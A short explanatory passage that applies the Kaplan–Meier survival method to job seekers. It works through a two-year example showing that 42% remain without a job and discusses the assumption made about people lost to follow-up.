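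The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, includes the people who are still looking and those who have dropped out of contact:

*Share without a job after two years* = (1 − 30 ÷ 100) × (1 − 20 ÷ 50) = 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%

On this calculation, 30% of applicants have a job after one year and 58% after two, so the median is in the second year. The method assumes that the 20 missing people were as likely to find jobs as those the program could still follow. If they were less likely, the true median would be later, possibly more than two years.
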